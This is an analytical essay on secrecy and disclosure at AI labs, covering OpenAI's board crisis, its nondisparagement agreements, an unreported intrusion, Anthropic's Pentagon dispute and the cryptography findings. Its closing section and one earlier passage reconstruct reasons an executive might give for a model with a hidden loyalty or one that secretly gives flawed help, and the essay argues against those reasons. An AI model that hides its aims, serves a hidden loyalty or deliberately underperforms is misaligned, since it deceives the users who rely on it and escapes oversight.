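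Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave executives a presentation on avoiding an arms race. He suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. According to several interviews and records from the time, Greg Brockman responded by proposing that OpenAI play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then the policy director, said the goal was to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every country needed to fund OpenAI and not doing so would be dangerous.

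Suppose, for illustration, that two countries can each pay a lab 1 unit for access. If only one pays, it gains an advantage worth 3 units and the other loses 3.

| | Other country doesn't pay | Other country pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't pay** | 0 | −3 |
| **Pay** | +2 | −1 |

Each country does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and end up at −1. They could have stayed at 0 by agreeing to ignore the lab. The lab collects 2 units and has started a race.

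Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor. They dropped it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI to governments. An OpenAI representative said people had batted around ideas for encouraging cooperation between countries, something like an International Space Station for AI, and that it was ridiculous to describe the discussions as anything more. Mowshowitz finds the reporting well documented and thinks the proposal was serious. Hedley and Clark have left OpenAI, and Clark now works for its rival Anthropic, but the account also rests on records from the time.

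The plan required governments to know about the technology, since they could not bid for it otherwise. It is still relevant because a lab that wants to keep AGI from governments has to show that it would be a better guardian, and a lab willing to sell to the highest bidder would not be. Executives explained the plan at a company meeting, which gave employees who thought it was dangerous a chance to object. The plan might have lasted longer if the executives had kept it to themselves.

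### An intrusion that the FBI did not hear about

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Cade Metz revealed the theft in The New York Times in July 2024.

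According to Metz's sources, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They also didn't consider the theft a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The first reason is normal for a company, since data-breach laws mostly protect people whose personal information has leaked. It is weaker for a company that has said its technology could endanger everyone. The second reason depends on who the hacker was, and the FBI was much better placed to find that out because it can compare one intrusion with others and obtain records that a company can't. Even if OpenAI was 95% sure that the hacker was acting alone, there was a one-in-twenty chance that a foreign government had its design notes, and a confidential call would have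 had little downside.

The reported reasons do not include fear of catastrophe, so this was not an example of the argument from high stakes. That argument would not have justified keeping the theft from investigators anyway, because the hacker already had the information and telling investigators about the theft would not have given it to anyone else. California has since begun requiring the largest developers to report some kinds of serious safety incidents to the state.

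### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He has said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denies.

That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. He expected AGI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce AI far beyond human ability, which would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He therefore called for locking down the labs.

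A spy could steal either a model's weights, which would give a rival the finished system, or the methods used to train it. Aschenbrenner thought the methods needed protection first, because labs were already discovering the ones that would lead to AGI. He estimated that these secrets might be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If the United States lost them, its lead might shrink from a year or two to a month or two, which would leave no time to pause over safety.

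He thought that no private company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone. Keeping one out would take data centers cut off from the internet, staff vetting of the kind used for nuclear secrets, offices built to prevent eavesdropping, and help from a government that knows how spies work. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and would not have to involve nationalizing the labs.

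Aschenbrenner also made an argument about legitimacy. If AI becomes powerful enough to overthrow governments, a lab's chief executive would hold a power that no private citizen should have. A government has courts, elections and a chain of command that have restrained military power before. On this view, a lab that hides AGI from an elected government is itself the danger. (Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he gains if investors come to share his expectations.)

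Daniel Kokotajlo later treated the labs' weak security as a reason to tell the public more, while Aschenbrenner concluded that the labs should make secrecy effective. If they could, Aschenbrenner's argument would be strong for keeping training methods and weights secret, but much weaker for concealing a system's abilities and dangers, which Kokotajlo wanted to disclose.

The Manhattan Project gives his plan only partial support. It had military guards, censored mail and federal vetting, yet Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design. A government project might also alarm China into starting its own. The checks and balances he relies on work only if Congress and the courts know what is happening, and a project secret enough to satisfy him might leave most legislators and judges uninformed, as the Manhattan Project did.

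Hiding AGI from a government could also remove a check on its use. Suppose a lab and a government would each wrongly approve a disastrous use of AGI 20% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. The risk of approving such a use is 20% if either controls the system alone, but 4% if both must approve. A lab that hides its AGI from the government gives up this protection, and so does a government that takes over the lab. Requiring both to approve would also block more sound uses. If each would wrongly reject a sound use 20% of the time, together they would block 36% of them. That is probably acceptable when a mistake could be permanent.

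### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic openly refused a demand from the U.S. Defense Department. The company had a $200 million contract with the department, and the military was already using its model Claude on classified systems. The department wanted a new agreement that would allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic's usage policy prohibits fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop the two restrictions. Amodei declined the day before the deadline.

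Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic said it would challenge the decision in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline, and Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. In August, Nolan still described Anthropic as the only outlier and reported that the Pentagon had ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products.

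The Pentagon's supporters can argue that voters elect a government to decide how to defend the country, and that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. An AI could combine camera footage and phone records that are harmless separately to follow millions of people at once. A supplier is also normally free to refuse a sale, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors.

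Whichever side is right, the disagreement was public, so Congress could change the law, a court could review the designation, customers could leave, and employees at other labs could take sides, as hundreds did. Anthropic could instead have accepted the terms and secretly trained Claude to perform badly at surveillance, though nothing suggests that it did. That might have prevented more surveillance, at least for a while, but officials would have been relying on a tool that its maker had sabotaged, and people who didn't know about the decision couldn't have challenged it.

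The punishment could discourage openness, because a lab that watched Anthropic lose its military business might keep its next objection to itself. A government that wants labs to be honest about what they won't do takes a risk when it treats an honest refusal as a hostile act.

### The cryptography findings

Less than a year later, Anthropic was cooperating with a different part of the same department. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The labs had promptly told the US government, which includes the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA), and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

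Earlier that year, in July, Anthropic had published similar research openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already replacing its older cryptography and choosing among new standards.

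The later findings were different because people depend on the vulnerable systems. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw within days, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Fixing them means moving an enormous number of devices and services to "post-quantum" standards, which rest on other mathematical problems. Publishing the method right away would help attackers long before most users could protect themselves. But people won't hurry to replace the old systems unless they know there is a weakness. The sensible course is to announce the danger and withhold the details.

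On December 2, the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their discoveries had prompted the warning. They said that the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public, and that they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later. The labs had restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*), and they will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They kept the weaknesses secret from the public until December 2 and have since withheld only the details.

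The weeks of secrecy had drawbacks. Rumors spread that Anthropic had broken RSA, a common encryption method, and cryptocurrency prices swung. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The labs also knew months before other companies that they needed to change their systems, although the delay between finding a flaw and announcing it always gives somebody a head start.

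The government had wanted more secrecy than this. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, but that doesn't mean the labs refused. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

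The NSA has tried to control academic research before. In the late 1970s, when academics began to publish strong cryptography, the government briefly imposed a secrecy order on one professor's invention. In 1981, a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Those disputes were public, so the researchers could argue about the terms.

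Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner whom the labs cite in their statement, supported careful disclosure that week but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each month that somebody hostile would independently find the same weakness, the chance that this had happened would be 26% after six months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years. Secrecy about the method is therefore useful only for a limited time, and only if people use that time to replace the vulnerable systems. Pausing the research would not stop hostile researchers, but it might leave defenders unaware of the next flaw.

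Goldwasser's argument is sound, even though it suits the labs, which want to continue the research. It also fits normal practice in cryptography, where people come to trust a system after many others have tried and failed to break it.

Telling only one government is harder to defend. People in other countries use the same cryptography, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can gain from a flaw that everyone else leaves unfixed. According to The Washington Post, the agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after learning that somebody had stolen its attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May, attackers used the code in WannaCry, which hit computers that still lacked the fix and disrupted hospitals across Britain. The US and British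 governments blamed North Korea. The NSA's public warning in December 2026 counts in its favor, since an agency that only wanted to exploit the new weaknesses would have kept quiet.

### When a lab has the better claim to decide

An elected government usually has better standing than a company to decide who should know about a public danger, because voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. But this standing belongs to the whole system of government, so an agency that acts without telling legislators or judges has only part of it. A secret request from the NSA, for example, has less authority than a law that Congress has debated.

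A lab's claim is strongest when a government wants it to take part in something. The lab may refuse and say why, as Anthropic did, because the government remains free to look elsewhere or change the law. A lab may also have good reason to resist if an agency asks it to hide a flaw the agency wants to exploit. People exposed to the flaw have a claim to be warned, although the lab could warn them without publishing a working attack.

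The claim is much weaker when the lab's only reason for hiding a system is that officials might shut it down. One of the main jobs of government is to stop private projects that endanger other people. The lab would need specific evidence that intervention would cause a worse disaster, and believing that it is careful is not enough.

A government can lose its claim to oversee AGI by canceling elections, ignoring its courts or preparing to use AI against its own citizens. A lab might be justified in hiding AGI from such a government, even if it had to lie, but the lab would still have less reason to hide the system from everyone else. Legislators, judges, officials of an allied democracy or an independent evaluator could examine the evidence in confidence, and at least one of them would probably be outside the ruler's control.

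Owners have a weaker claim than elected governments, because they represent only their own interests. But they have a right to know what their money pays for, and a founder who sells a company has usually been well paid to accept that. A founder who can't accept it can demand written limits before the sale, publish them, and name an outside body with the power to enforce them. DeepMind's founders obtained a contract but gave the public no way to tell whether it still applied.

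## What boards and staff were not told

Governments and parent companies may have different aims from an AI lab, but its directors and employees have usually joined because they share its mission, and they already have a legal duty to keep its secrets. An executive who withholds information from them for humanity's sake therefore has to argue that they would misuse it, for example by stopping work that should continue. OpenAI is a good place to look for this reasoning because many of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

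### Why a safety board depends on candor

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had to judge whether the company was developing AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. They could not check what the chief executive told them about this against sales, profits and the share price, as an ordinary company's directors can when judging financial performance. The independent directors held no equity and had other jobs, so they depended heavily on the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

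Candor requires volunteering what an overseer needs to know, as well as answering questions truthfully. A director who doesn't know that a partner is testing a new model in India won't ask whether the model passed its safety review.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said in a video deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But she said the structure needed leaders who kept the board informed.

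David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers without managing the organization, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its main jobs. He considered it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000 and asked him to assume that their version of the facts was true. His testimony therefore concerns what a board should expect and doesn't establish what Altman did.

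### The firing and Sutskever's memo

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because the board had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, and sent them a 52-page memo at their request. On its first page he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss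 Altman. He also sent the directors a memo criticizing Brockman.

The memo dates from the time, and Sutskever swore that it expressed his view, but much of its content was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, apparently after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to several other people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

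Murati confirmed part of this account under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she accused Altman of telling one person one thing and another person the opposite, and of sometimes deceiving her and others. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and after the firing she pressed the directors to justify it more fully. Field (2026) writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's own records mostly make her story more confusing.

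Both witnesses have since founded competing AI companies. Sutskever still has a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Making Altman look bad would therefore not serve all of his interests.

### The matters in dispute

The table separates four kinds of evidence. "Documented" means there is a record from the time, an official filing or an admission by the company involved. "Sworn" means a witness said it under oath. "Reported" means journalists obtained it from interviews or documents. "Disputed" means someone involved contests the claim or what it implies.

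| What critics say Altman did | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Sworn; importance disputed | It was a research release based on an existing model |
| Did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund | Ownership documented; silence alleged in an interview; importance disputed | The arrangement was temporary and he had no financial interest |
| Told the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features when it had not | Reported | General denial of dishonesty |
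| Did not mention a test in India that skipped a safety review | Test documented; silence reported | General denial of dishonesty |
| Misreported legal advice about a safety review to Murati | Sworn; disputed | "Not a big deal", according to OpenAI |
| Misled a director about McCauley's view of Toner | Sworn; disputed | General denial of dishonesty |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She said this made her think Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson and Lopatto 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released it without any communication to directors. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him,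 so she is not a neutral witness.

Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply explains why executives might have thought the launch too minor to report, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account.

The startup fund invested outside money in young AI companies. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, though he repeatedly said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. Regulatory filings confirm that he was the legal owner until March 2024, when OpenAI transferred control to someone else. The company said his ownership was temporary and that he had neither invested in the fund nor stood to profit from it. If so, he may have thought there was nothing to disclose, but directors need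 to know about such an arrangement to decide whether a colleague has a conflict of interest.

Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that in December 2022 Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial ones, which let users adapt the model to particular tasks and use it as a personal assistant. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes the investigation.

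As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about the "breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early model without completing a required review. Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefing. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the test had not used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that it had. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian release as one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing.

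Murati claimed that Altman misreported the legal team's advice to her about a later model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* quotes her testimony that she had confirmed that what Altman was saying and what Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department, was saying "were not the same thing", which she called a "misalignment". Farrow and Marantz reported that Kwon had written to her that he was "confused where sam got that impression". This evidence is stronger than most of the rest because a message from the time supports a sworn account. It doesn't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood Kwon, and he made the statement to an executive, not to the directors.

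The last dispute began in October 2023, when Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. McCauley alleged in testimony that Altman had misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he had supported removing Toner. In 2024 Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with a former director "with more grace and care".

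Toner told the court that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and not on any single cause. A pattern can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but outsiders will find this one hard to assess because nobody has published a list of what Altman did tell the board. If a conscientious chief executive forgets to tell the board about one important matter in twenty, three omissions in sixty would be normal, but three in ten would be very suspicious. The directors knew far more than outsiders do about what Altman told them, although people tend to remember surprises better than routine briefings.

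Some of the evidence favors Altman. He and Brockman had invested in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, but ABC7 News reports that the board knew about their interests and that neither man voted on a proposed deal to buy power from it. Zilis was uneasy about the deal, but her complaint was that it was a strange bet on an unproven technology, not that anything had been concealed.

### The review, the denial and the verdict

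After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. But it also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer.

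WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors might still have lost trust partly because of what Altman told them about safety reviews, without believing that any particular product was unsafe.

OpenAI did not publish a full report, and Farrow and Marantz wrote that none existed because the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor said the oral briefing made a written report unnecessary and called the review thorough and independent. Some people close to it complained that the investigators had focused too narrowly on the days around the firing. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without the findings on each allegation. Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024) quotes a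 joint statement in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. This is evidence of his candor, but only after the firing, when he had good reason to be careful with his directors. Altman testified in May 2026 that he was honest.

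The jury and judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not decide whether Altman had been honest with the board. The jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

### What motive fits the evidence

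There is no public evidence that Altman kept anything from the board because of the stakes. The information-hazard argument would not fit these matters either. OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT to the public, so telling six directors a day earlier could not have helped a reckless rival, and knowing who owned an investment fund would not help anyone build an AI.

Fear of interference is a better candidate. An executive might believe that nervous directors would delay a product, that Google would then take the lead, and that everyone would be less safe as a result. That would be the full argument from high stakes, but an executive who cared only about sales would fear the same delay. Telling the two motives apart would require a message or testimony linking the silence to concern about catastrophe.

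A commercial motive would explain the disputed safety reviews fairly well, since reviews slow releases. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, testified that the company became more focused on products during her time there. This explanation is weaker for ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as a free "research preview" without expecting a huge success.

Farrow and Marantz reported a private understanding that Altman would resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. The board learned of it only later and was alarmed that two colleagues seemed to hold a power that belonged to the board. Brockman said that the understanding was informal and that Altman had volunteered it. A personal motive could explain the dispute over Toner's seat. It might also explain this understanding, although a promise to resign on request would seem to make Altman's position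 less secure.

The managerial explanation is that Altman told people what they wanted to hear and put off arguments. Murati described something like this, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman has also attributed some of the criticism to his having been "too much of a conflict avoider". This explanation covers colleagues' complaints about jobs and responsibilities, which involved neither a product launch nor the fate of humanity. It is the best supported of the three explanations, partly because Altman and his critics both offer versions of it, but he may have had different motives on different occasions.

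Whatever the motive, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", McCauley testified, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She treated the higher stakes as a reason for more disclosure.

### The directors' own secrecy

The clearest appeals to the stakes in this dispute came from Altman's critics, who also acted in secret. Farrow and Marantz reported that Sutskever told another director he didn't think Altman should "have his finger on the button". The directors held private discussions for weeks. The memos included cellphone photographs, apparently taken to avoid leaving traces on company devices. Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

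Toner has defended the secrecy on similar grounds, saying Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected its plan. The critics also feared retaliation. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati after she gave him critical feedback, though Sutskever had not spoken to the human resources executive who attended some of Altman and Murati's meetings.

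This is the half of premise 4 about interference, with Altman as the person who would interfere. The argument is better here than when an executive uses it against a board, because the directors hid their deliberations from someone who answered to them and whom they had the authority to dismiss. Auditors, similarly, don't usually warn a manager before inspecting the accounts. The directors also meant to announce the result.

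But this justification does not cover all of the secrecy. Sutskever could have asked Kwon about the legal advice, and Kwon's message to Murati suggests that he would have supported her account. Outside lawyers could have checked the other claims in a short, confidential inquiry and discarded any that were false. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

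The need for secrecy was much weaker after the board fired Altman, yet the directors, on legal advice, still gave almost no explanation. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had learned of the decision only moments before it took effect. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had rarely met. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever testified that he was trying to save the company.

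Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent. Her answer is a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity ahead of the company, but the executives were being asked to accept the loss of the company without seeing the evidence that was supposed to justify it.

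That same weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Merging with a rival the directors considered safer would have fit the spirit of OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor, but staff who had been told nothing might well have seen it as a takeover.

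It is hard to say how much the secrecy affected the outcome. As a hypothetical example, if it raised the chance of removing Altman from 50% to 95% but cut the chance that his removal would last from 60% to 20%, the overall chance of success would fall from 30% to 19%. The directors seem to have concentrated on getting him out rather than on making his removal last. But employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the investor suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. With that much money at stake, a full explanation might not have changed many minds.

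Sam Altman was back as OpenAI's CEO less than five days after the board fired him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, so the people most worried about the board's lack of information could no longer demand more.

Directors can fail to be candid too. Zilis and Musk had agreed not to disclose that he was the father of her children. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish the story. The board let her stay, and she testified that she did not discuss her work there with Musk. Her reason for silence was private and understandable, but her colleagues had been sharing confidential plans with someone whose closest ties were to a co-founder who had left after a struggle for control.

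### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Employees can be an informal check on a lab's leaders if they know what is happening and can talk about it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or with the team told Farrow and Marantz that the team received 1% to 2%. OpenAI disputes this. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the pledge a "pretty effective retention tool". If the lower figures are right, people stayed to do safety research because of a promise that the company did not keep.

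Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. That month, Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing it for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the restriction existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay.

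A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, such as a training method. A non-disparagement agreement also covers opinions based on public facts, so fear of helping a rival can't justify it. The ban on mentioning the agreement turned withholding into secrecy, in this report's terms, because the public could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was not allowed to voice them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case against secret AGI projects appeared earlier, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. The signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read them closely.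 OpenAI apologized, removed the terms, and released most former employees from their promises.

The episode is better documented than most of the allegations about the board, and fear of catastrophe played no visible part in it. The agreements look like an aggressive version of ordinary corporate practice. They mattered more at OpenAI because the company had said publicly that its technology might be extremely dangerous, and the people who had just left were best able to say how it was handling that danger.

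Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such terms. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and that some had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection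 because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- Employees would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization.
- Companies would let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
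- Companies would not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, since an employee could be wrong about a danger and reveal something harmful while trying to expose it. The unilateralist's curse applies here as well, because among a thousand employees, the most alarmed one decides whether to disclose. The letter partly addresses this by asking staff to use the anonymous channel first, where an adequate one exists, so that a reviewer sees the concern before the public does.

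OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also said it already had an anonymous hotline, which it had announced along with the WilmerHale findings. A hotline is useful if the people who answer it are independent of the executives whom callers complain about. But its reports go to the company's own board, which may itself be poorly informed, and the letter had also asked for a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

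### What Anthropic's supporters say they heard

The dispute over Anthropic is about an assurance that supporters say they received in private. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the largest version outperformed competitors on most common tests. Several people in the AI safety community objected because they had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. According to the writer Gwern Branwen, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, left a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

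This is a secondhand report of one person's understanding, and no recording or written promise has become public. Anthropic's leaders plausibly said something like this. Amodei said on a podcast in 2022 that the company should not race ahead or build models much bigger than other people's, and Zarkesh's letter describes an early aim of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. But listeners who hoped for a commitment may have mistaken an aim for one.

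Anthropic's published position has always been less restrictive. In its 2023 statement on safety, it argued that it needed to work with the most capable models to study their dangers. It said that it did not want to speed up progress and would be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities, but it set no limit on how capable its own products could be. On LessWrong, some people who thought Anthropic had strongly implied restraint also accepted that it had made no explicit promise. One can also argue that Claude 3 was only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4 and did not meaningfully advance the frontier.

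In April 2023, TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which Anthropic told potential investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If Anthropic was still assuring safety-minded supporters of its restraint at that time, it was giving the two audiences very different impressions. If those assurances were a year or two older, Anthropic may simply have changed its mind. That would not be deception, but people who had given money or taken jobs because of the earlier plan deserved to be told.

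When it was founded, Anthropic could have published its policy on staying behind the frontier without creating an information hazard. Such a policy contains nothing a rival could use to build a more powerful model, and announcing it might have reassured competitors who were deciding how fast to go. Publication would also have let supporters hold the company to the policy, or learn before committing themselves that the company had made no firm promise.

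## From hidden research to hidden behavior in models

An AI lab can hide what its models do as well as what its researchers have discovered. Someone who accepts the argument from high stakes might see little difference between the two. They might reason that if a lab may keep a training method from a careless rival, it may also sell that rival a model that secretly gives bad advice. The extreme case is a hidden loyalty, in which a model is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group.

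Hiding a model's aim goes further than hiding research. A lab that keeps a discovery private leaves other people roughly where they were, but a model with a hidden aim affects people who rely on it and wrongly believe it is doing its best for them. This deceives them even if nobody at the lab tells a lie. The model may also keep its aim after the people who ordered it have left or changed their minds.

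### Three reasons an executive might give

No AI executive has publicly defended a hidden loyalty, so these reasons are reconstructions.

An executive might want a model to secretly hinder dangerous users. If the model openly refuses to help a reckless developer build a more powerful AI, the developer will rephrase the request or buy a competitor's model. Flawed help could delay the developer by months. This reasoning also assumes that the lab can reliably recognize dangerous users, and that hindering them secretly prevents more harm than refusing them.

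This reasoning fails when the lab targets the wrong person. A customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets deliberately flawed work may use it. Customers never agreed to that, and it harms other users too. Suppose a model gives poor answers to 5% of questions about designing AI chips, and its maker secretly spoils another 1%. About one in six poor answers would then be deliberate, and users couldn't tell which. Secretly hindering a dangerous rival could even make it more dangerous, because flaws hidden in its safety tests may lead it to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

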